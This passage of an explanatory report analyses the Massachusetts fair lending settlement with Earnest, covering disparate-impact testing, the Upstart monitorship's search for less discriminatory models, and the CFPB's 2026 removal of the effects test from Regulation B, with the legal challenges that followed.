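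For this reason, Relman Colfax advises against using controls when first measuring the effect of a fully automated model. Controls are more useful for human decisions, where the aim is to find out whether an underwriter treated similar people differently. Earnest would therefore do well to test its models without controls and its underwriters' overrides with them.

Any test by race must also rely on estimates of applicants' race. The method Relman Colfax used combines an applicant's surname with the area where they live to produce a probability for each group. An applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half a person in each group, and if the lender approves the loan, each group gets half an approval. The resulting averages can be useful even though the method often can't identify an individual's race. However, Relman Colfax considered the averages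 too unreliable for American Indian and multiracial applicants.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

If a test finds a disparity, the lender should search for a less discriminatory model that performs equally well. The Upstart monitorship is a rare public example of such a search.

It grew out of the dispute over Upstart's use of school data. In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil rights organization, to let Relman Colfax test its model. Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping schools by test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that schools with very high minority enrollment would not, on average, count against their graduates.

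The first tests covered applicants from early 2021. LDF (2021) reported no significant price disparities for any protected group but a significant approval gap between Black and white applicants. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reported that the approval ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90 in early 2022. The firm noted that such gaps are not unusual in credit models.

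Relman Colfax then trained many variations of the model and looked for ones that reduced the gap without losing too much accuracy. It focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4:

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error, in points on Upstart's measure | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Change in accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

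Model 4 brought the ratio for every tested group to at least 0.90, but Relman Colfax would not recommend it because its error was larger. Model 2 did less to close the gap, but its extra error was within the uncertainty about how well the existing model would perform. That uncertainty was 10 points, or about 5 on a stricter calculation. The firm concluded that Model 2 would probably have been a viable replacement, although Upstart had updated its model before the firm finished the analysis.

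A separate experiment suggested that small differences in accuracy may not last. Relman Colfax trained two simplified models on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other's, but on loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points higher. However, the firm had used some later data to choose which variables to remove, which may have affected the result.

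Upstart accepted most of the firm's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but not its standard for deciding when an alternative model is accurate enough. Upstart wanted to compare the two models' accuracy directly, and argued that a looser standard would damage its business because lenders and investors depend on its predictions. The profit estimates partly support that argument, but they assume the existing model predicts perfectly, which it doesn't.

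The two sides never agreed. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), warned that lenders may rarely adopt an alternative model if it must match the existing one exactly. Even an elaborate testing program could then "largely favor process over substantive change."

Paragraph 75 requires Earnest to test and modify its models to ensure they comply with fair lending law, but no paragraph expressly requires it to search for a less discriminatory model or specifies how much accuracy to give up for one. The settlement also does not specify which groups to compare, which metric to use or what size of gap requires action. Although the state accuses Earnest of failing to test for disparate impact, the term does not appear in the company's duties. Earnest could run a test every year, find a ratio of 0.87 and argue that it does not need to do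 anything.

### Who checks the results?

Earnest's reporting deadlines run from the date the assurance was filed in court. The company had 180 days to review its compliance with ECOA, Regulation B and the settlement, then 90 days to correct any problems, and another 60 days to send the Attorney General a written report. Her office's press release of 10 July 2025 describes the assurance as already filed, so the first report was due no later than early June 2026. Annual reports must follow for three years. The duties to test and keep records have no stated end date, but after about 2029 Earnest will no longer have to report on them routinely.

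Earnest may hire an outside reviewer for the initial assessment but doesn't have to, so it can choose its own tests, run them and report the results. The main check is paragraph 87, which lets the Attorney General request raw data about Massachusetts consumers. Her office could test the data itself, although one state may have too few applicants to reveal anything but a large disparity.

The public gets even less information. LDF promised regular public reports when it announced the Upstart monitorship, but Earnest has no duty to publish anything, and paragraph 90 protects its confidential information. As of early December 2026, neither Earnest nor the Attorney General appears to have published a compliance report or any test results, so borrowers cannot tell whether Earnest is fully complying.

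## How much of a precedent is the settlement?

The settlement is not a legal precedent. A court ruling can bind later courts because a judge has decided a disputed point of law, but no judge ruled on the allegations against Earnest. The state never had to defend its legal theories against a motion to dismiss. Another lender facing the same allegations could contest all of them, and a Massachusetts judge would be free to ignore the Earnest agreement.

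Lenders can still use the settlement to see what the Attorney General is willing to pursue, and they can copy its terms into their own compliance programs. Their lawyers were making both points within two weeks of the settlement.

### How lenders' lawyers read it in 2025

In *Disparate Impact Lives*, an alert published by the law firm Paul Hastings five days after the announcement, Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) advised financial institutions to keep testing for disparate impact because state agencies and private plaintiffs could still sue over it. They considered the states' powers stronger than the federal government's in many ways. A state can enforce its own consumer and anti-discrimination laws and, under the Dodd-Frank financial reform act of 2010, some federal laws, including ECOA. Some states were also hiring staff who had just left the CFPB.

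Frost Brown Todd similarly told lenders to avoid abrupt changes to their fair lending policies. In *No AI Law?*, an article for the law firm Hudson Cook, Metrey (2025) called the settlement a roadmap for what regulators expect of automated lending. These firms sell compliance advice, so they have some reason to make a settlement sound important. But the advice was sensible, because a lender that already tested its models would save little by stopping and would risk a state investigation.

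The lawyers differed more on what was new. Gray and colleagues saw a "tried-and-true" theory with AI as the new element. They noted that the long dispute over the cohort default rate had faded as lenders adjusted their practices. Metrey emphasized that Massachusetts had challenged AI underwriting without an AI statute.

Metrey's point is probably more useful for predicting later cases. The case's connection to AI is weak, since the disputed scorecard was built by hand. But other states could copy the method, because every state has some kind of consumer protection law, though some are much weaker than Chapter 93A. A state that relies on such a law doesn't have to wait for its legislature to define and regulate AI.

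The claim that Earnest failed to test its models, which Gray and colleagues and Frost Brown Todd both list last among the allegations, could reach the most lenders. To prove it, the state mainly needs to show that a company has no test results, whereas proving disparate impact requires application records, estimates of each applicant's race and a statistical comparison. The claim is therefore easier to bring, but a court would have a reason to reject it, because the missing test may have harmed nobody.

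### The federal retreat

Federal policy already opposed disparate-impact liability. On 23 April 2025, eleven weeks before the settlement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order can direct agencies but can't amend a statute.

The CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the final rule unchanged on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a client note from the law firm Husch Blackwell, this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency in charge of Regulation B had taken the position that ECOA does not authorize disparate-impact liability.

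Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion violates ECOA only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it to favor or disfavor people because of that characteristic. A lender would still break the law if it chose the school default rate to keep Black applicants out, but not if it chose the rate because it seemed to predict default, however large the racial disparity. Massachusetts described Earnest's scorecard in the second way and never alleged that the company was trying to exclude anyone by race.

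### Does ECOA cover effects?

The CFPB's main argument rests on ECOA's wording. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), it treated language about an action's consequences as central. The Fair Housing Act forbids a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The main employment discrimination law similarly covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. ECOA simply forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other listed grounds, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination.

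Critics had a good reply from the same Supreme Court decision. A separate section of the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other real estate transactions. Like ECOA, it bans discrimination without mentioning effects, yet the Court held that it also covers disparate impact. If that wording covers effects in mortgage lending, it is not obvious why similar wording shouldn't cover them in student loan refinancing.

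The CFPB answered that the mortgage section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless unless neutral factors could create liability. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, allow what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status or using age in a credit score. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on an exemption that Congress added well after it passed the original section, as the agency concedes in a footnote.

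The two sides also disagreed about ECOA's punitive damages provision, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was "intentional". Critics inferred that some violations must be unintentional. The CFPB replied that the word could distinguish degrees of intent, such as recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. A simpler answer is that a lender can break ECOA's rules on rejection notices by accident, so the word has a purpose even if the statute doesn't cover disparate impact.

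The legislative history gives the critics more support. The Senate committee report on the 1976 amendments said courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects" of a lender's practices. Consumer advocates also pointed out that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB gave both facts little weight against the statute's text. It counted only two federal appeals courts that had found disparate-impact liability under ECOA, neither with much analysis, and two that had assumed it without deciding. By contrast, all nine appeals courts that had considered the question under the Fair Housing Act recognized such liability before Congress amended that law.

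The CFPB also argued that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to take race into account, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Critics replied that the agency had given no example of a lender doing this, and that borrowers, unlike college applicants, don't compete for a fixed number of places.

Commenters argued that disparate-impact claims matter most for automated models because intent is hard to prove. The people who build a model may never have considered race. The CFPB answered that liability could burden AI developers and make it harder to use their models to expand access to credit. It said the gap was Congress's choice in any case.

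The critics have the better argument on the history, but the CFPB probably has the better one on the text, which the current Supreme Court tends to put first. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, expects the question to reach the Court and says the conservative majority may well agree with the agency.

### The lawsuits against the rule

The first challenge began on 27 May 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) names the plaintiffs as two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS provides statistical analysis to lenders and other clients, and SolasAI develops software. Their lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart's model, according to American Banker's *CFPB sued over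 new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

In their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs call the rule a "drastic turn, without justification" from the agency's longstanding reading of ECOA. They also criticize its cost-benefit analysis as a collection of generalizations. According to Orrick (2026), they also claim that the CFPB's acting director held the post unlawfully, which would invalidate the rule regardless of what ECOA means.

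The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. Judge Beryl Howell gave the two sides until 12 January 2027 to finish filing their arguments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The losing side will probably appeal.

The second suit is closer to Earnest. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League, a civil rights group, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in the federal district court in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with LDF, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The plaintiffs challenge the removal of the effects test, along with new limits on two other protections: the ban on discouraging people from applying, and lending programs for disadvantaged groups. In early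 December 2026, the case was only five weeks old.

A win for either set of plaintiffs could restore the old regulation, but that regulation's commentary was too tentative to settle what ECOA means. A court could also strike down the new rule for a procedural defect without deciding whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

### Which of the state's claims would still work?

The Earnest allegations would fare very differently if Massachusetts brought them against another lender for conduct after July 2026.

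| Allegation | Paragraphs | Legal basis | Effect of the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| School default rate and green card rule violated ECOA | 42, 48 | ECOA, through Chapter 93A | Much weaker |
| The same practices were unfair in themselves | 43, 49 | Chapter 93A alone | No direct effect |
| Inaccurate rejection notices | 53, 54 | ECOA's notice duty and Chapter 93A | None |
| Uncontrolled decisions by underwriters | 34 | Chapter 93A alone | No direct effect |
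| Failure to test | 62 | Chapter 93A alone | No direct effect, but less support |

The claims in paragraphs 42 and 48 are weaker but still viable. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means, so Massachusetts could ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading. The green card claim would be harder to win because federal agencies have also withdrawn their statement on immigration status.

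ECOA also gives a defense to lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A lender that relied on the new regulation from July 2026 could therefore avoid ECOA liability for that period even if the plaintiffs in Washington or Massachusetts win.

For older loans, the lender would have to argue that the old regulation was wrong. The CFPB's reasoning supports that argument, because the agency says that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it. On this view, if ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact now, it didn't in 2017 either, when Earnest was still using the school default rate.

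### Can Chapter 93A do the work alone?

The claims in paragraphs 43 and 49 don't depend on ECOA, but they can succeed only if a judge agrees that a neutral lending rule can be unfair because of whom it harms. The closest support is *Commonwealth v. Fremont* (2008), in which Massachusetts's highest court upheld an injunction against a subprime mortgage lender. The court accepted that the loans were probably unfair under Chapter 93A, relying partly on the principle behind a predatory lending statute that didn't cover them. A judge could use ECOA's history similarly. But the court's reason was that borrowers were likely to lose their homes, and the case did not concern discrimination.

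Chapter 93A also exempts conduct that federal or state regulators permit. A lender could argue that Regulation B permits neutral criteria, because it allows creditors to consider any information they don't use to discriminate. Massachusetts could reply that a practice isn't permitted merely because ECOA doesn't forbid it. The Earnest settlement doesn't resolve this argument, which the new rule has made more important.

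In the failure-to-test claim (paragraph 58), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office treats the lack of disparate-impact tests as a failure to control "fair lending risks". If disparate impact no longer violates ECOA, the state has to explain what legal risk the lender should have tested for.

One answer may be Chapter 151B, the state's anti-discrimination law. In *Burbank Apartments v. Kargman* (2016), Massachusetts's highest court accepted that tenants could bring disparate-impact claims under it. That was a housing case, so it doesn't settle whether student borrowers can do the same. Still, a future complaint would be stronger than the Earnest one if it included a Chapter 151B claim wherever the statute covers the loan.

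The claims about rejection notices are the safest to bring again in another case. ECOA separately requires lenders to give specific reasons for a rejection, and the 2026 rule didn't change that duty. The state also doesn't have to estimate anyone's race, because it can compare the reasons in the notices with what actually lowered the applicants' scores. This part of the case may be the most useful against lenders with complex models, because a company that can't explain its model's decisions will struggle to give accurate reasons for them.

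Earnest itself can't use the federal change to get out of the settlement. It waived any challenge to the agreement's validity in paragraph 100, and paragraph 101 requires both parties' signatures or a court order for any amendment. The bans on the school default rate and the green card rule don't depend on ECOA. A change in regulatory guidance can trigger an extra test, so the CFPB's retreat could be a reason for Earnest to test its models again.

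The duty to comply with "fair lending laws" is more open to argument. Earnest could say the federal part now covers only intentional discrimination, while the Attorney General could say state law still requires lenders to consider the effects of their practices.

### New Jersey's rule and the constitutional challenge

New Jersey took a more direct approach on 15 December 2025, when its Division on Civil Rights adopted a regulation on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. Unlike the Earnest settlement, the regulation applies generally, covering employment, housing, home lending, public accommodations and contracting. State officials have said its provisions on automated decision-making apply to lending.

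The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA), which represents more than 2,000 companies in real estate finance, sued in federal court to block the rule on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports three of its main objections:

- A plaintiff can rely on national, state or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants.
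- The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the disparity is large or statistically significant.
- In housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative would have met its goal.

These descriptions come from the MBA, which has an interest in making the rule sound extreme. If they are accurate, New Jersey has answered several questions that the Earnest settlement leaves open, mostly in plaintiffs' favor.

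The MBA argues that the safest way for a lender to comply is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. Suppose a lender is considering raising its minimum income from $50,000 to $60,000. It finds the change would barely improve its predictions but would exclude many more Black applicants, so it keeps the lower figure. Every applicant faces the same cutoff regardless of race, but the lender chose that cutoff partly because of its racial effect.

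The dispute is mainly about whether that choice is itself discrimination. The argument seems much stronger against a lender that uses different cutoffs for different races, or that adjusts its rules until approvals match a racial quota, than against one that drops a criterion with little predictive value. The Earnest settlement contains no quotas and doesn't require the company to consider any applicant's race in a decision. Even so, a broad ruling for the MBA could undermine the state's objection to the racial effect of the school default rate.

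The MBA also claims that federal law overrides New Jersey's rule. This claim looks harder to win, at least under ECOA, which preserves state credit discrimination laws unless they are inconsistent with it. ECOA also bars the CFPB from finding a state law inconsistent if the agency determines that the law gives applicants greater protection. In the 2026 rule, the CFPB acknowledged that lenders may still face disparate-impact liability under state laws and said it had no authority to tell them how to comply with those laws. The MBA's best answer is that a law can't protect applicants by pushing lenders to consider race, but that answer relies on its constitutional argument.

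No judge had ruled on the case when Romero reported it on 4 September. A ruling on equal protection would matter far more to Massachusetts than one on the details of New Jersey's rule, because the state can't avoid a constitutional problem by relying on Chapter 93A instead of a discrimination statute.
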